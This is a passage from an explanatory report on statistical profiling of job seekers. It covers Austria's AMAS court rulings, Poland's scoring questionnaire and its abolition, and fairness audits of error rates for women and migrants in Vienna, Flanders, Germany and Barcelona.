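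Its objection does reveal a problem with accuracy as a measure of quality. If the AMS found a programme that got half of group C into work, half its forecasts for that group would be wrong until it updated the model. Allhutter and colleagues fear that an agency keen to protect its accuracy figures might subtly change its practice in ways that help its bad forecasts come true. The documents contain no evidence that this happened. The AMS did not address the argument in its letter to the Ombud, written a month after the Board's report appeared, but it did present the new counselling as a service designed for people in group C.

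### Four decisions about one system

The legal dispute was about whether the AMS had the right to process people's data in this way and who made the decisions. On 19 August 2020 the data protection authority banned AMAS from the start of 2021, ruling that the law did not give the AMS a sufficient basis for it. The AMS appealed, and in December 2020 the Federal Administrative Court ruled in its favour. The authority then appealed to the high administrative court, which overturned that judgment in 2023 and ordered a new review.

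On 1 September 2025 the Federal Administrative Court again found for the AMS. The case concerned Article 22 of the European Union's data protection regulation, which restricts significant decisions about people made solely by automated means. PPC Land, a trade news site, reports that the court found AMAS lawful because advisers kept meaningful authority and could override the system. According to Eurofound, the court allowed no further ordinary appeal, but the authority could still file an extraordinary one.

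The ruling came too late for AMAS because the AMS had already been required to delete the data, so Eurofound's phrase about the system's "continued use" is misleading. The judgment may matter for other scoring systems that leave the final decision to staff. It does not show that the rule would have directed help to the right people, because the court did not have to decide that question.

The finding that advisers were free to decide is also in tension with the efficiency argument for AMAS. According to the Austrian Academy of Sciences, AMAS could make counselling more efficient only if advisers adopted its classification mostly as a matter of routine. An adviser who reconsidered every score would satisfy the court but save little time. Nationwide use never began, so it is unknown how advisers would have behaved.

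### Who would have lost help

The documents cannot show who lost help. In April 2019 Buchinger wrote that the AMS had so far only analysed and categorised people and had not yet treated anyone differently because of the model. Clients could already ask which group they were in, so an adviser might have acted on a score informally, but no published document records whether any did. The labour ministry (BMASGK) promised in a public leaflet, *AMAS Arbeitsmarktchancen-Assistenzsystem* (2019), that an outside research institute would observe the introduction and report regularly. Those reports could have followed individual clients if the full system had gone ahead.

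The best available indication comes from Eppel and colleagues, who reconstructed the three groups for people unemployed between 2014 and 2017. They had no access to the original scores, so they used similar characteristics and adjusted the cut-offs to 55% and 30% to get groups of about the right size. On average, 28% of unemployed people were in the low group. They made up 58% of participants in social enterprises and non-profit projects and 35% of those on wage subsidies. More than 70% of participants in training courses and course grants already came from the middle group.

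The plan would therefore have affected people in the low group (C) who relied on subsidised work the most. How many of them would have lost a place depends on the exceptions. About 62% of the group had been out of work for a long time, and the AMS had promised to reserve part of its budget for the long-term unemployed, but it had not decided how much a person's score should count in allocating that money.

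## Poland: what leaks, a lawsuit and a state audit revealed

Austria planned to concentrate expensive programmes on people with middling prospects but never did so nationwide. Poland applied a similar rule in every local job centre from 2014 to 2019. The labour ministry kept the scoring secret, and outsiders learned how it worked from leaked papers and from files the ministry handed over after losing a lawsuit.

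### When nearly everyone has priority

Before the 2014 reform, Polish law gave priority to groups at particular risk in the labour market, such as single parents, the long-term unemployed, and young and older people. These groups made up around 90% of the unemployed just before the reform, according to *Politics and algorithmic articulation of law* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur, 2025). In 2011, less than 13% of registered job seekers got a place on any support programme. Even if every place had gone to someone in a priority group, about six in seven people in those groups would have gone without.

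Legal priority therefore decided very little, and caseworkers made the actual choices. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska report in *What Makes an Ideal Unemployed Person?* that critics accused caseworkers of creaming by favouring higher-skilled people. Critics also complained that the choices were opaque and differed between districts.

The ministry presented profiling as the solution, saying that a single computer tool would apply the same criteria everywhere, make spending "rational" and match help to each person's needs. The ministry had no direct authority over job centres, which had belonged to local government since 2000, but it could draft legislation and develop the software the centres used. Increasing funding for programmes was politically difficult, although unemployment had reached 13.4% when work on profiling began in 2012.

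Officials also wanted to deal with people they believed did not want a job. Registering as unemployed brought free health insurance, and job centres complained that many people registered only for that. The ministry had tried to separate insurance from registration but could not get the finance ministry to agree. With profiling, it could leave these people insured and stop offering them programmes.

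### Scoring one person

The tool was a questionnaire with 24 questions. Eight covered details such as age, sex, education, disability and length of unemployment, which the software took from the person's file. A counsellor filled in the other sixteen during an interview by choosing from fixed lists. Each answer scored between 0 and 8 points, and more points meant lower "employability". The maximum total was 155. A total above 22 put a person in profile II, and a total above 59 put them in profile III.

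A hypothetical 52-year-old woman lives in a remote village. She left school after lower secondary level and has been out of work for more than two years. Her mother is ill, so she does not know when she could start a job. The table gives the published points for her answers.

| Answer | Points |
|---|---|
| Aged 50 or over | 5 |
| Woman | 1 |
| Lower secondary education or less | 8 |
| Out of work for 24 months or longer | 6 |
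| Lives in a remote village | 5 |
| Knows no foreign language | 7 |
| Thinks the job centre should find her work | 7 |
| Registered mainly for health insurance | 4 |
| Would not register if she had other insurance | 4 |
| Has prepared no job application in the past month | 4 |
| Wants work to provide for herself and her family | 1 |
| Cannot tell when she could start | 8 |
| **Total** | **60** |

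If her other answers score 0, she is in profile III by one point. A man who gave the same answers would have 59 points and be in profile II, with access to most programmes. Naming help with finding work as her main reason for registering would also have put her in profile II, because that answer scores 0 instead of 4, but it would not have changed her chance of getting a job.

A plain total like this one only approximates the software's result. According to Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur, the software kept two separate sums, one for a person's distance from the labour market and one for their readiness to work, then multiplied the sums by coefficients before comparing the result with the cut-offs. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska instead describe a simple sum.

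### Where the points came from

A team of officials from the ministry and eight job centres chose the questions and the first set of points through what its members called "brainstorming", "disputes" and "discussions", without any statistical analysis. The ministry tried out the questionnaire in 24 job centres in 2013. A statistician joined only late in the work, to improve the questionnaire's reliability and calibrate the formula. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur note that an academic article from 2020 wrongly described the result as AI.

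Unlike the Austrian and Australian models, the Polish tool had no prediction target and was not trained on records of who found work. Sztandar-Sztanderska, Kotnarowski and Zieleńska (2021), in *Czy algorytmy wprowadzają w błąd?*, explain that its designers treated employability as a hidden trait, much as a psychologist treats mathematical ability, which helps to explain which problems a pupil can solve. By the same logic, a job seeker's "distance from the labour market" would have to explain her age and the village she lives in, which makes no sense.

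The ministry defended the tool's quality with a statistic called Cronbach's alpha, which measures how closely the answers on a scale correlate. Researchers usually want a value above 0.7. The readiness scale started at 0.395, and the ministry changed the scoring until the value passed 0.7. The distance scale had still not reached 0.6 by December 2014.

A scale can have a high alpha and still fail to predict who will find work. Changing the points to raise alpha can even make the predictions worse. Sztandar-Sztanderska and colleagues find it odd, for example, that knowing no foreign language scored 7 points, while being out of work for between one and two years scored 2.

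The ministry also set the size of each profile before deciding who belonged in it. It first calibrated the formula to put 20% of job seekers in profile I, 60% in profile II and 20% in profile III. It later changed the shares to 15%, 70% and 15%, and estimated that the change would affect more than a tenth of the unemployed, "a group of hundreds of thousands of people".

An agency with a fixed budget has to set a cutoff somewhere, and Australian officials also moved thresholds for reasons unrelated to job seekers' needs. But the Polish ministry told job centres that each profile grouped people with similar needs, without testing whether this was true. A change in the planned share of job seekers in each profile could move someone to a different profile even if her circumstances had not changed.

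### What each profile could get

The law set the allocation rule, which gave the widest choice to the middle group.

| | Profile I | Profile II | Profile III |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points (plain total) | 0–22 | 23–59 | 60–155 |
| Help available | Mainly job placement; some other programmes if "justified" | Full range, including training, internships, subsidised work and start-up grants | Outsourced services and optional programmes |
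| Job-search duties | Yes | Yes | No |
| Longest action plan | 180 days | 540 days | 720 days |
| Planned share of job seekers | 20%, later 15% | 60%, later 70% | 20%, later 15% |
| Actual share at year end, 2015–2019 | About 2% | 63–68% | 29–35% |

Limiting help for the easiest cases should reduce creaming, but in Poland the limit applied to only about one job seeker in fifty. Even they could get a start-up grant or training if the job centre thought it justified. Flaszyńska (2020), in *Profilowanie pomocy dla osoby bezrobotnej*, reports that start-up grants made up 5.0% of all the help job centres recorded for profile I and 3.2% for profile II. These shares do not give a job seeker's chance of getting a grant, but they do show that some people in profile I received expensive help.

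The limit on profile III had a much larger effect. Outsourced services were small in scale, and job centres rarely ran the optional programmes. People in profile III mostly got job referrals, conversations with a counsellor and careers advice. Internships made up 0.8% of their help, compared with 9.9% for profile II. This was parking imposed by law, and it applied to about twice as many people as the ministry had planned. Flaszyńska attributes the growth of profile III partly to the economic recovery, since those who stayed on the register were increasingly people with little chance of a quick return to work.

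Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska estimate that the limits may have affected 300,000 to 400,000 people a year, counting everyone in profile III. At the 2011 rate of fewer than 13 in 100, at most about 50,000 of them would have got a programme in a year under the old system, and fewer if caseworkers were already passing over hard cases. The others lost the right to apply for a programme they would probably not have received.

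Profile III was the best result for some people because it let them keep their health insurance without having to look for work or risk a penalty for refusing a programme. In the first half of 2019, 41% of people who registered gave insurance as their main reason for doing so. A person who wants only insurance loses nothing when a job centre stops offering courses, but someone with poor health and few qualifications who wants to work may lose a great deal. The tool put both in the same group because it added points for unwillingness to points for disadvantage.

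### Bonuses for placements

Flaszyńska reports that job centres also had a performance target, "employment effectiveness", which measured their success in getting people into work. Centres earned rewards for it, and a high rate brought staff a bonus. Staff were poorly paid and often thought of the bonus as a fourteenth month's pay. In her view, the bonus drew their attention to "easier" clients, whom they could get into work at least for a time.

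Her account describes the incentive and does not measure whom staff chose. But the incentive was more direct than in the American training centres, where awards could not go to staff. It also applied to profile II, where the allocation rule left staff the most freedom. About two-thirds of job seekers were in that profile, with plain totals from 23 to 59, and there were not enough places for all of them. A counsellor who wanted the bonus could pick the people near 23 without breaking any rule.

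The rule and the bonus both worked against people in profile III. Some programmes were optional for job centres, and running them for people who were unlikely to find work could only lower a placement rate based on participants. Changing just the rule or just the bonus might have achieved little, because the law would still have barred people in profile III from regular programmes if only the bonus had gone, and staff would still have had a financial reason to pass them over if only the rule had.

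### How the formula became public

The law named the three profiles and the help available to people in each, but it did not explain how to sort people into them. The ministry refused several times to release the questionnaire and its scoring, arguing that the unemployed would manipulate their answers. In 2014 the online magazine Dziennik Internautów published a leaked copy of the questionnaire, together with internal material for job centre staff.

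The Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group, asked for the scoring rules in the summer of 2015 and sued when the ministry refused. That October it published a report based on statistics from 100 job centres and on interviews with officials and unemployed people. Its main demands were fair and public criteria and a right to appeal against the result (Fundacja Panoptykon, 2016). On 5 April 2016 an administrative court in Warsaw ruled that the formula was public information.

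The ministry later voluntarily gave researchers its internal statistical reports. These were even more informative than the questionnaire because they recorded how the ministry had adjusted the points and fixed the size of each profile.

The ministry's fear of manipulation had some basis. Flaszyńska writes that once the questionnaire was circulating online, some people gave the answers that led to profile III so that the job centre would lose interest in them. This was possible only because so many points depended on what people said about their motives, which, unlike their age, they could change after reading the leaked document.

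### The law and the code

Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur compared the law with the scoring rules. The statute required help "appropriate" to a person's "needs". A ministerial regulation listed 15 factors to consider without assigning them weights, so a counsellor could have weighed them case by case, but the software gave every answer a fixed number of points.

Some questions changed the meaning of the law. The regulation mentioned a person's "reasons" for registering, but the questionnaire accepted only one. The regulation also listed readiness to adapt to the labour market's requirements, which the questionnaire turned into a question about what people would do to improve their chances. The ministry's handbook treated almost any answer to it as a good sign. The options included working without a contract, although the Labour Code requires a written one. Others were moving house, working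 abroad and commuting for more than an hour and a half, none of which the law required of unemployed people.

In Poland, the team had a first version of the questions and points by 31 January 2013, more than a year before parliament passed the law in March 2014. Legal scholars often attribute such gaps to programmers translating law into code, but this work began before there was a law to translate. In 2015, after the legislative process was over, the ministry changed the profile shares without telling parliament or the public.

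Interviews with participants suggest that this was more than a coincidence. Several saw the tool as a practical way around problems they could not solve openly, such as the shortage of money and the link between registration and health insurance. Ministry and job centre officials made the important choices, and the statistician had a narrow task.

The ministry deliberately misspecified the formula's objective. The law aimed to give each person help that suited their needs, but the ministry tuned the formula to produce groups of a set size. Better questions or more accurate answers would not have corrected that mismatch.

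### How counsellors used the tool

Officially, the software only made a recommendation, and a counsellor who disagreed could change the profile and record a reason. But counsellors accepted 99.4% of results in the first half-year, and more than half of those who did the profiling never changed one. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur put the share of results changed over the system's life at below 4%. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, staff mostly lacked the time to consider results in detail, and some feared trouble with their supervisors if anyone later questioned a decision.

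Staff rarely changed profiles, and the ministry took this as a sign that the tool worked. It noted in one report that the results had not caused "mass opposition" among staff, and relied on this instead of properly testing whether the scores measured employability. Yet the ministry acknowledged in its own documents that staff avoided making changes. It later added a list of standard reasons to make changing a profile easier.

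Counsellors could also change the result less visibly, by rephrasing questions. In a representative survey of counsellors at 190 job centres in 2019, 82% said they did this in at least half of their interviews. Two-thirds said job seekers had difficulty answering some questions, and 61% said that in at least half of their interviews they met a situation that the list of answers did not cover. During the trial, for example, people had mentioned homelessness and criminal records as obstacles to finding work, but neither was on the list, which had no "other" option.

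A counsellor could therefore steer the result without overriding it. Suppose the counsellor asks the woman in the village whether she would also like help finding a job, and she says yes. If the counsellor records that as her main reason for registering, her total falls from 60 to 56, the software recommends profile II, and the records show that the counsellor agreed with the recommendation.

Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska (2022), in *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer*, found that counsellors were critical of the algorithm but reluctant to override it, and that some worked around it without openly correcting the result. AlgorithmWatch adds that staff sometimes adjusted the outcome to match what the unemployed person expected.

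This may explain an apparent conflict in the figures. In the 2019 survey, 58% of counsellors said they always or mostly corrected a profile that seemed wrong, yet very few profiles changed. Counsellors may have overstated how often they made corrections, seldom disagreed with the software, or dealt with the problem earlier by choosing different answers. The override rate doesn't show which of these happened, or whether counsellors steered people towards help or away from it.

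### What job centres, auditors and judges objected to

In spring 2016 the ministry surveyed the job centres, and 327 replied. Flaszyńska reports that 44.6% said profiling did not help them direct assistance better, and another 21.4% found it hard to say. AlgorithmWatch describes the first group as finding profiling "useless" in their daily work, which goes further than the answer they gave. Far more job centres objected to the allocation rule than to the scoring, with 87.8% saying they thought the law allowed the wrong kinds of help for each profile. They also had an interest in looser rules, which would give them more choice over whom to help.

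The Supreme Audit Office, which oversees public spending, reported in 2019 that job seekers in most of the job centres it inspected had trouble understanding some of the questions, which could have put them in the wrong profile. The auditors called excluding profile III from programmes "discriminating" and contrary to the right to equal treatment. According to AlgorithmWatch, single mothers, disabled people and rural residents were more likely than others to end up in that profile.

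The extra point for women was small, but it probably did more harm than a similar deduction would have done in Austria. There, a lower score could move a woman from the top group into the middle one, where she would get more help. In Poland hardly anyone was in the top group, so an extra point was more likely to push a woman out of the middle group than into it.

The evidence for unequal access is strong, because the law restricted what people in profile III could get. The auditors also concluded that the lack of support had helped keep people in this group unemployed. Continued unemployment alone would not prove that, because the questionnaire was meant to identify people who would struggle to find work anyway.

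The Commissioner for Human Rights, Poland's ombudsman, challenged the profiling rules in December 2016, partly because unemployed people had no adequate way to contest their profile. The Constitutional Tribunal's unanimous judgment, Trybunał Konstytucyjny's *Wyrok z dnia 6 czerwca 2018 r. Sygn. akt K 53/16* (2018), struck down the provision that left the method of profiling to a ministerial regulation, because the constitution requires a statute to govern what the state collects about people. The judges found the lack of a separate appeal constitutional and gave parliament 12 months before the provision lapsed.

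In the same case, the data protection authority told the Trybunał Konstytucyjny that consent to profiling was not voluntary, since anyone who refused lost their status as unemployed. Almost a year earlier, the minister had answered the ombudsman's complaint about the lack of an appeal by arguing that accepting help was optional and that people could ask for a new profile at any time.

In April 2019, parliament abolished the profiles after criticism from the ombudsman, the auditors, campaigners and job centres themselves. It could have responded to the ruling by writing the list of data into the statute, leaving the points and the restrictions on profile III unchanged. Its lower house had conceded the legal point but still called profiling necessary.

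### After the profiles

Job centres stopped assigning profiles on 15 June 2019. Under the rules that Flaszyńska described in 2020, they could offer any unemployed person any form of help listed in the employment law. They had to draw up an individual action plan within 60 days of registration, taking account of the person's education, experience and ability to work. They also had to contact the person at least once every 60 days.

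The questionnaire remained as an optional aid for counsellors. The ministry removed references to profiles, allowed written answers and added questions about the help people wanted. Job centres no longer had to calculate a score. But the ministry kept the formula for the distance and readiness scales to preserve the reliability of the measurement, even though researchers had serious doubts about what the scales measured.

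Broad groups also remain in Polish employment policy. Urząd Statystyczny w Bydgoszczy's *MRPiPS-01 Najczęściej zadawane pytania (FAQ)* (2026), official guidance on reporting statistics, describes unemployed people under 30 as being in a special situation on the labour market.

Abolishing the profiles gave people who had been in profile III the right to be considered for regular programmes again. It also restored job centres' wide choice of clients, which critics had blamed for creaming before 2014. Where a high placement rate still brings a job centre money, its staff have the same reason as before to choose the clients who are easiest to place.

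## Statistical audits of who is misclassified

Poland's labour ministry never properly tested whether its scores identified the people who would struggle to find work. Researchers have tested Austria's AMAS, the Flemish model and trial models built on German records by comparing people's scores with what later happened to them, and by counting the mistakes separately for women, migrants and other groups.

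### Two errors and who bears them

A score can be wrong about someone in two ways. In a false all-clear, a man scores as easy to place, gets little help and is still out of work months later. He bears most of the harm. In a false alarm, a woman scores as hard to place and gets a course, although she would have found a job without it. The agency pays for a course she didn't need, and whoever could have used her place misses out. Moving the cut-off usually reduces one kind of error and increases the other.

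The meaning of "false positive" depends on what the model predicts. AMAS predicted success, so its false positives were people wrongly expected to find work. The Flemish and German models predict long unemployment, so their false positives are people wrongly expected to stay unemployed for a long time. A high false positive rate therefore means too little help in Austria and unneeded help in Flanders.

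For AMAS's group A, the people with high chances who were to get the least help, the usual measures are:

- Precision: of the people in group A, the share who do find work.
- Recall: of the people who find work, the share the model had put in group A.
- False positive rate: of the people who do not find work, the share the model had put in group A anyway.

Low precision and a high false positive rate are bad for job seekers. Low recall is mainly bad for the agency, which then offers expensive programmes to people who will soon be working.

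### Young job seekers in Vienna

The AMS published only precision. In *Fairness in Algorithmic Profiling*, Achterhold, Mühlböck and colleagues (2025) calculated all three measures in what they describe as the first empirical evaluation of AMAS's fairness. They used a survey of people who registered as job seekers in Vienna between April and September 2014, linked to official employment records, and kept the 678 who were under 25.

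The researchers matched 15 variables to those in AMAS and scored each person with the coefficients that the AMS had published for young adults. They had to approximate two of the variables, taking health from a survey answer and counting a woman as having care duties if she had a child. Anyone who scored above 66% went into group A and everyone else into group B, since AMAS's rules kept young people out of group C. The researchers then checked who had worked for at least 90 days in the seven months after registering.

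They tested the scores on 30% of the sample, about 200 people, and used the rest to train other models for comparison. Accuracy, the share of people classified correctly, was 67%. Precision was 50%, recall 15% and the false positive rate 7%. For 1,000 such job seekers, these rates give roughly the following counts.

| | Found enough work | Did not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A (less help) | 48 | 48 | 96 |
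| Group B (full access to help) | 270 | 634 | 904 |
| Total | 318 | 682 | 1,000 |

Half of the 96 people in group A would have lost access to most programmes and then failed to find enough work. A larger number, 270, were in group B but found work. The AMS's precision figures leave out these costly mistakes. A rule meant to stop the agency paying to support people who would find work anyway would have identified only about one in seven such people.

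Accuracy is a poor guide to how well AMAS worked. An agency that put all 1,000 people in group B without looking at their records would classify 682 of them correctly, so AMAS's 67% accuracy was no improvement. The scores contained some information, since half the people in group A found work, compared with about a third of the whole sample. In pairs of one person who found work and one who did not, AMAS ranked the two correctly 65% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

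Achterhold and colleagues conclude that AMAS did not predict well enough for use in practice. The low recall supports this conclusion, at least for young people in Vienna. But they had no advisers' forecasts for the same people, so they could not show that advisers would have done better.

### Why young women got more false all-clears

In the Vienna data, AMAS overestimated women's chances of finding work. The share of women it put in group A was 19 percentage points higher than the share of men, but the share who found work was only nine points higher. Public criticism had instead concentrated on the points the model deducted for being a woman.

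The paper's other figures imply that about 21% of the young women who would not find enough work were placed in group A, which got less help, compared with about 2% of the young men in the same position. Nearly all the people wrongly placed in group A were therefore women.

AMAS used different equations for different populations, which explains the apparent contradiction. The main equation, for people with four years of complete records, deducted 0.14 for being a woman, while the one for young adults added 0.20. Under the published coefficients, a 22-year-old man has a 63% chance at the start of his unemployment if he has a vocational qualification, a service occupation, good health and no earlier spells on the register, and lives in a type 3 labour market. This puts him in group B. A woman with the same record has a 68% chance and goes into group A. If she has a child, her chance drops to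 42%, which puts her in group B.

The man and the woman differ by only five points, but their scores fall on opposite sides of the cut-off that decides who can get a course. A cut-off can therefore turn a modest difference in average prospects into a large difference in treatment. The difference in prospects may also be smaller than it appears. Achterhold and colleagues suggest that young women might have found work more often because they took more short-term jobs, which the 90-day target would count as success.

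The main equation probably had the opposite effect. Among adults with complete records, it would have wrongly steered more men than women away from help. Holl and colleagues report that 80% of the forecasts for group A were right for both men and women. The group included 39% of men and 21% of women, so about 78 in every 1,000 men and 42 in every 1,000 women would have been wrongly placed in it.

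### Why the agency's figures were higher

The 50% precision in Vienna is far below the agency's own figures. Holl and colleagues give 80% for group A, and Achterhold and colleagues quote 73% from the AMS's 2020 documentation.

Chance could explain part of the gap but is unlikely to explain all of it. Only about 20 people in the test sample were in group A, and if 10 of 20 forecasts are right, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 27% to 73%. However, the researchers got similar results when they scored all 678 people. About 65 of them would be in group A, which would narrow the range to roughly 38% to 62%.

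The way the AMS counted its successes may matter more. AMAS based its forecasts on past job seekers with the same characteristics, so everyone in group A matched a set of past cases in which more than 66% had found work. If the AMS checked its forecasts against those same cases, precision for group A could not have been below 66%, even if the characteristics did not help predict outcomes for new clients. The smallest sets had only ten people, so the share who found work could easily exceed 66% by chance. A footnote in the document by Holl and colleagues suggests that the AMS did use the same cases, because it describes the cases in the table of success rates as those used to make the estimates.

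The lower figure is also open to doubt. The Vienna sample covers one city in 2014, while the AMS built its 2018 model on national records from 2015 and 2016. The researchers also had to use the published regression, which only approximated the matching method AMAS used.

A footnote in their paper describes the coefficients as base-10 logarithms of the AMS's published odds ratios, but the formula for converting a total into a probability needs natural logarithms. If the researchers did use base 10, they pushed every forecast towards 50% and put too few people in group A, which would lower recall. The footnote is more likely to be a mistake, because the coefficient for a vocational qualification would multiply a young person's odds of finding work by more than 12 if it were a base-10 logarithm, but by a more believable three if it were a natural logarithm.

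### What correcting for bias cost

Achterhold and colleagues then tried to reduce the differences between women and men. AMAS's coefficients were fixed, so they could only adjust its results afterwards, in effect using a different cut-off for each sex. They also trained a new regression on the Vienna data and corrected it in four ways.

The simplest method, reweighting, makes some people count for more in training than others. Women who had not found work got a weight of 1.10, men who had found work 1.15, and women who had found work 0.85. Another method recodes the records so that a person's sex is hard to infer from them. A third limits how closely the scores can vary with sex while the regression is trained. The last sets separate cut-offs.

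| Model | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | False positive rate | Women's share in group A minus men's | Women's false positive rate minus men's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMAS | 67% | 50% | 15% | 7% | +19 | +19 |
| AMAS, separate cut-offs | 64% | 38% | 13% | 11% | +2 | +4 |
| New regression | 69% | 55% | 31% | 13% | +30 | +23 |
| – reweighted | 66% | 48% | 22% | 11% | +10 | +9 |
| – recoded records | 64% | 43% | 29% | 19% | +9 | +6 |
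| – limit in training | 66% | 49% | 24% | 13% | +12 | 0 |
| – separate cut-offs | 65% | 45% | 28% | 17% | +3 | +3 |

The last two columns are in percentage points. The new regression found twice as many of the people who would get work, but it exaggerated the difference between the sexes even more than AMAS did. Every correction narrowed that difference but lowered accuracy by three to five points.

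The researchers regard this loss of accuracy as modest, but for AMAS the drop from 67% to 64% understates the effect on job seekers. Among 1,000 people, the number with a false all-clear would rise from 48 to about 70. The false positive rate would fall from about 19% to 13% for women and rise from almost nothing to about 9% for men. The correction would therefore make the errors more equal partly by taking help away from men who needed it. These figures rest on very few people, since an increase of 22 in 1,000 amounts to four or five people in the test sample.

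The sample is too small to settle which correction is best, but it shows that a fairness target needs a limit on the total number of errors, because an agency could otherwise meet the target by treating more people badly.

### More false alarms for migrants in Flanders

Sam Desiere and Ludo Struyven published the main audit of a model in everyday use in 2021. It covers Flanders, where the employment service gives priority to people with a low chance of finding work. They compared the Flemish model, which predicts who will be unemployed for more than six months, with a simple rule for selecting people. *Fairness in Algorithmic Profiling* (Kern, Bach and colleagues, 2021) summarises the results.

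The model was more accurate than the rule, but it raised more false alarms about migrants, disabled people and older people than about others, and this imbalance was greater than under the rule. The service had deliberately left sensitive characteristics out of the model, but other information, such as language skills, partly revealed them.

Suppose that 40% of the migrants who will find work within six months speak poor Dutch, compared with 10% of others who will find work in that time. A model that flags people for poor Dutch will then wrongly flag migrants four times as often as others, even if it has no record of where they were born. Removing language skills from the model would reduce this imbalance, but it would then miss more people who struggle to find work because of their Dutch. Desiere and Struyven found this trade-off in the Flemish data, where greater accuracy came with greater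 imbalance.

Later papers seem to disagree about how the cut-off affected the imbalance. Achterhold and colleagues write that the share of minority groups fell at higher cut-offs, while a later paper by the German team says that discrimination was greatest at more restrictive ones. Both could be right if the cut-off applies to the chance of finding work, as it does in the Flemish service's rule. A higher cut-off would then be less restrictive, because raising it from 35% to 50%, for example, would put more people in the priority group.

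Desiere and Struyven call the imbalance discrimination, although in Flanders a false alarm brings earlier help. A migrant who would have found work anyway gets a call from a counsellor that someone else might have needed more. The help can still be a burden, for example if she has to attend a course she does not need. Under Austria's planned rule, the same pessimistic score could have moved her into group C and excluded her from most programmes.

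### Three rules for the same German scores

Germany leaves profiling to its caseworkers, but *When Small Decisions Have Big Impact* (Kern, Bach and colleagues, 2024) tested what would happen if the country used a score. The sample covered 643,690 spells of unemployment among 303,724 people between 2010 and 2016, making it nearly a thousand times larger than the Vienna sample. About 15% of the spells lasted more than a year.

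They built four types of model, from ordinary regression to machine-learning methods that combine many decision trees, using up to 157 pieces of information about each person's background and work history. They trained the models on earlier years and tested them on spells that began in 2015 and 2016. They then applied three allocation rules to the same scores: help the 10% at highest risk, the 25% at highest risk, or the middle 50%, an idea they took from Austria.

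Of every 1,000 unemployment spells that began in 2016, about 128 lasted more than a year. Helping the 10% that the best model ranked at highest risk would have reached 37 of these and missed 91, and would also have helped 63 people who would not have become long-term unemployed. Helping the top 25% would have reached 74 and missed 54, but would also have helped 176 people who were out of work for less than a year.

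These results are typical of such models, and the paper cites studies from other countries in which statistical models predicted long-term unemployment better than caseworkers did. Accuracy is again misleading, because the best model classified about 85% of spells correctly under the top 10% rule, while a forecast that nobody would become long-term unemployed would have been correct for about 87%.

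The choice of rule had a much larger effect on migrants than on women. The table shows how much more or less likely each group was to get help than everyone else, in percentage points. It uses the best model in the 2021 version of the study. That model had no information on sex or nationality.

| | Women | Non-Germans | Non-German men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual difference in long-term unemployment | +1 | −2 | −5 |
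| Help the top 10% | +3 | −6 | −8 |
| Help the top 25% | +7 | −12 | −17 |
| Help the middle 50% | −3 | +23 | +25 |

Non-Germans were slightly less likely than Germans to become long-term unemployed, but the models exaggerated the difference. Kern and colleagues found that under both high-risk rules, the models more often missed long-term unemployment among non-Germans, especially men, than among Germans. In Flanders, by contrast, migrants were more often wrongly flagged as high risk.

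Under the middle rule, non-Germans were much more likely than Germans to get help, because more of their scores were in the middle of the scale. The people and the forecasts had not changed, so examining the model alone could not have shown whether it would favour or harm migrants.

One drawback of the middle rule is that it classifies similar people less consistently. The researchers compared each person's classification with those of the five most similar people in the data. With the best model, the classifications matched about 93% of the time under the top 10% rule, but only 77% of the time under the middle rule. This is probably because the middle group has two borders, so more people have near-identical neighbours who are classified differently.

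The German measure is also imperfect because it counts anyone who leaves the register within a year as a success, even if they have no job. If migrants leave without a job more often than Germans do, the first row of the table understates their difficulties.

### People missing from the records

All these audits cover only people whom an employment service has registered and scored, so they cannot count those who dropped out earlier. A recent audit in Barcelona illustrates the problem, although it concerns shortlists for job vacancies rather than access to training.

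*Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026) examined about 497,000 pairings of candidates and vacancies at Barcelona Activa, the city's employment agency, between 2017 and 2022. Staff there choose whom to recommend to employers after searching TalentClue, a commercial database that can filter candidates by age and sex.

The agency's staff shortlisted women less often than men for some types of job, but the totals did not show this, since women were 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired. For jobs paying €15,000 to €24,000 a year, staff shortlisted 7.4% of women and 9.5% of men. For full-time jobs, the rates were 9.0% for women and 11.9% for men, while for part-time jobs they were almost the same. An audit of AMAS or the Flemish model could miss a similar pattern if it checked only how many women and men got help, and not whether they got an expensive course or a short workshop.

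People aged 55 and over did not appear in the data, although they make up 15.6% of the city's labour force. The agency may have failed to reach them, staff may have filtered them out, or someone may have removed them when preparing the data. Barcelona Activa does not record whom a search leaves out or which search terms staff use, so Galdón-Clavell could not tell which had happened. She also had no data on qualifications or experience, so the gaps between women and men do not prove discrimination.

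Older people are one of the groups that creaming is most likely to harm. If an agency never registers them, or a search excludes them before anyone looks at their profiles, they are missing from the agency's error rates, which may look better as a result.

### Outcomes that help has already changed

The audits count anyone who found work as someone who did not need help, although some people found work because they had help. In Vienna, advisers were already sending young people on programmes in 2014, and Achterhold and colleagues could not account for help given after the first interview. Some of the 270 people in every 1,000 who found work despite being in group B may have done so because of a course, but the table counts them as false alarms.

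Help can also distort the count in the other direction. Someone who spends five of the seven months on a full-time course has little chance of working for 90 days before the period ends, so she counts as having failed to find work, even if she would have found a job quickly without the course. In the German data, time on a programme does not interrupt a spell of unemployment, so a long course can turn a short spell into a long one.

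About 28% of the Vienna sample had taken part in an AMS programme in the four years before the survey. Excluding them left precision almost unchanged at 48% and raised recall from 15% to 22%. This is reassuring about the effect of earlier help, but the test does not account for help received during the seven months used to judge whether a forecast was right.

Error rates do not measure how much people gain from a programme, so even perfect forecasts would not settle the main question about creaming. If a model correctly predicts that the shop assistant and the labourer from the first section will both stay out of work, its error rates are the same whichever of them gets the only place on a course, although she would gain far more from it.

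Equal error rates for women and men, or for migrants and others, have the same limitation, because a service could achieve them while sending everyone to courses that don't help. Error rates also don't measure hardship. If the bookkeeper who has fled a violent partner finds a job within three months, an auditor will record the help she received as a false alarm.

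## Experiments on who benefits from support

A rule that puts the middle group first assumes that people with poor prospects gain little from support programmes. The audits could not test this assumption because they did not measure gains. Some researchers have tested it using lotteries that decided who got support, and others by comparing participants with similar people who did not get it.

### Why placement records cannot show who gains

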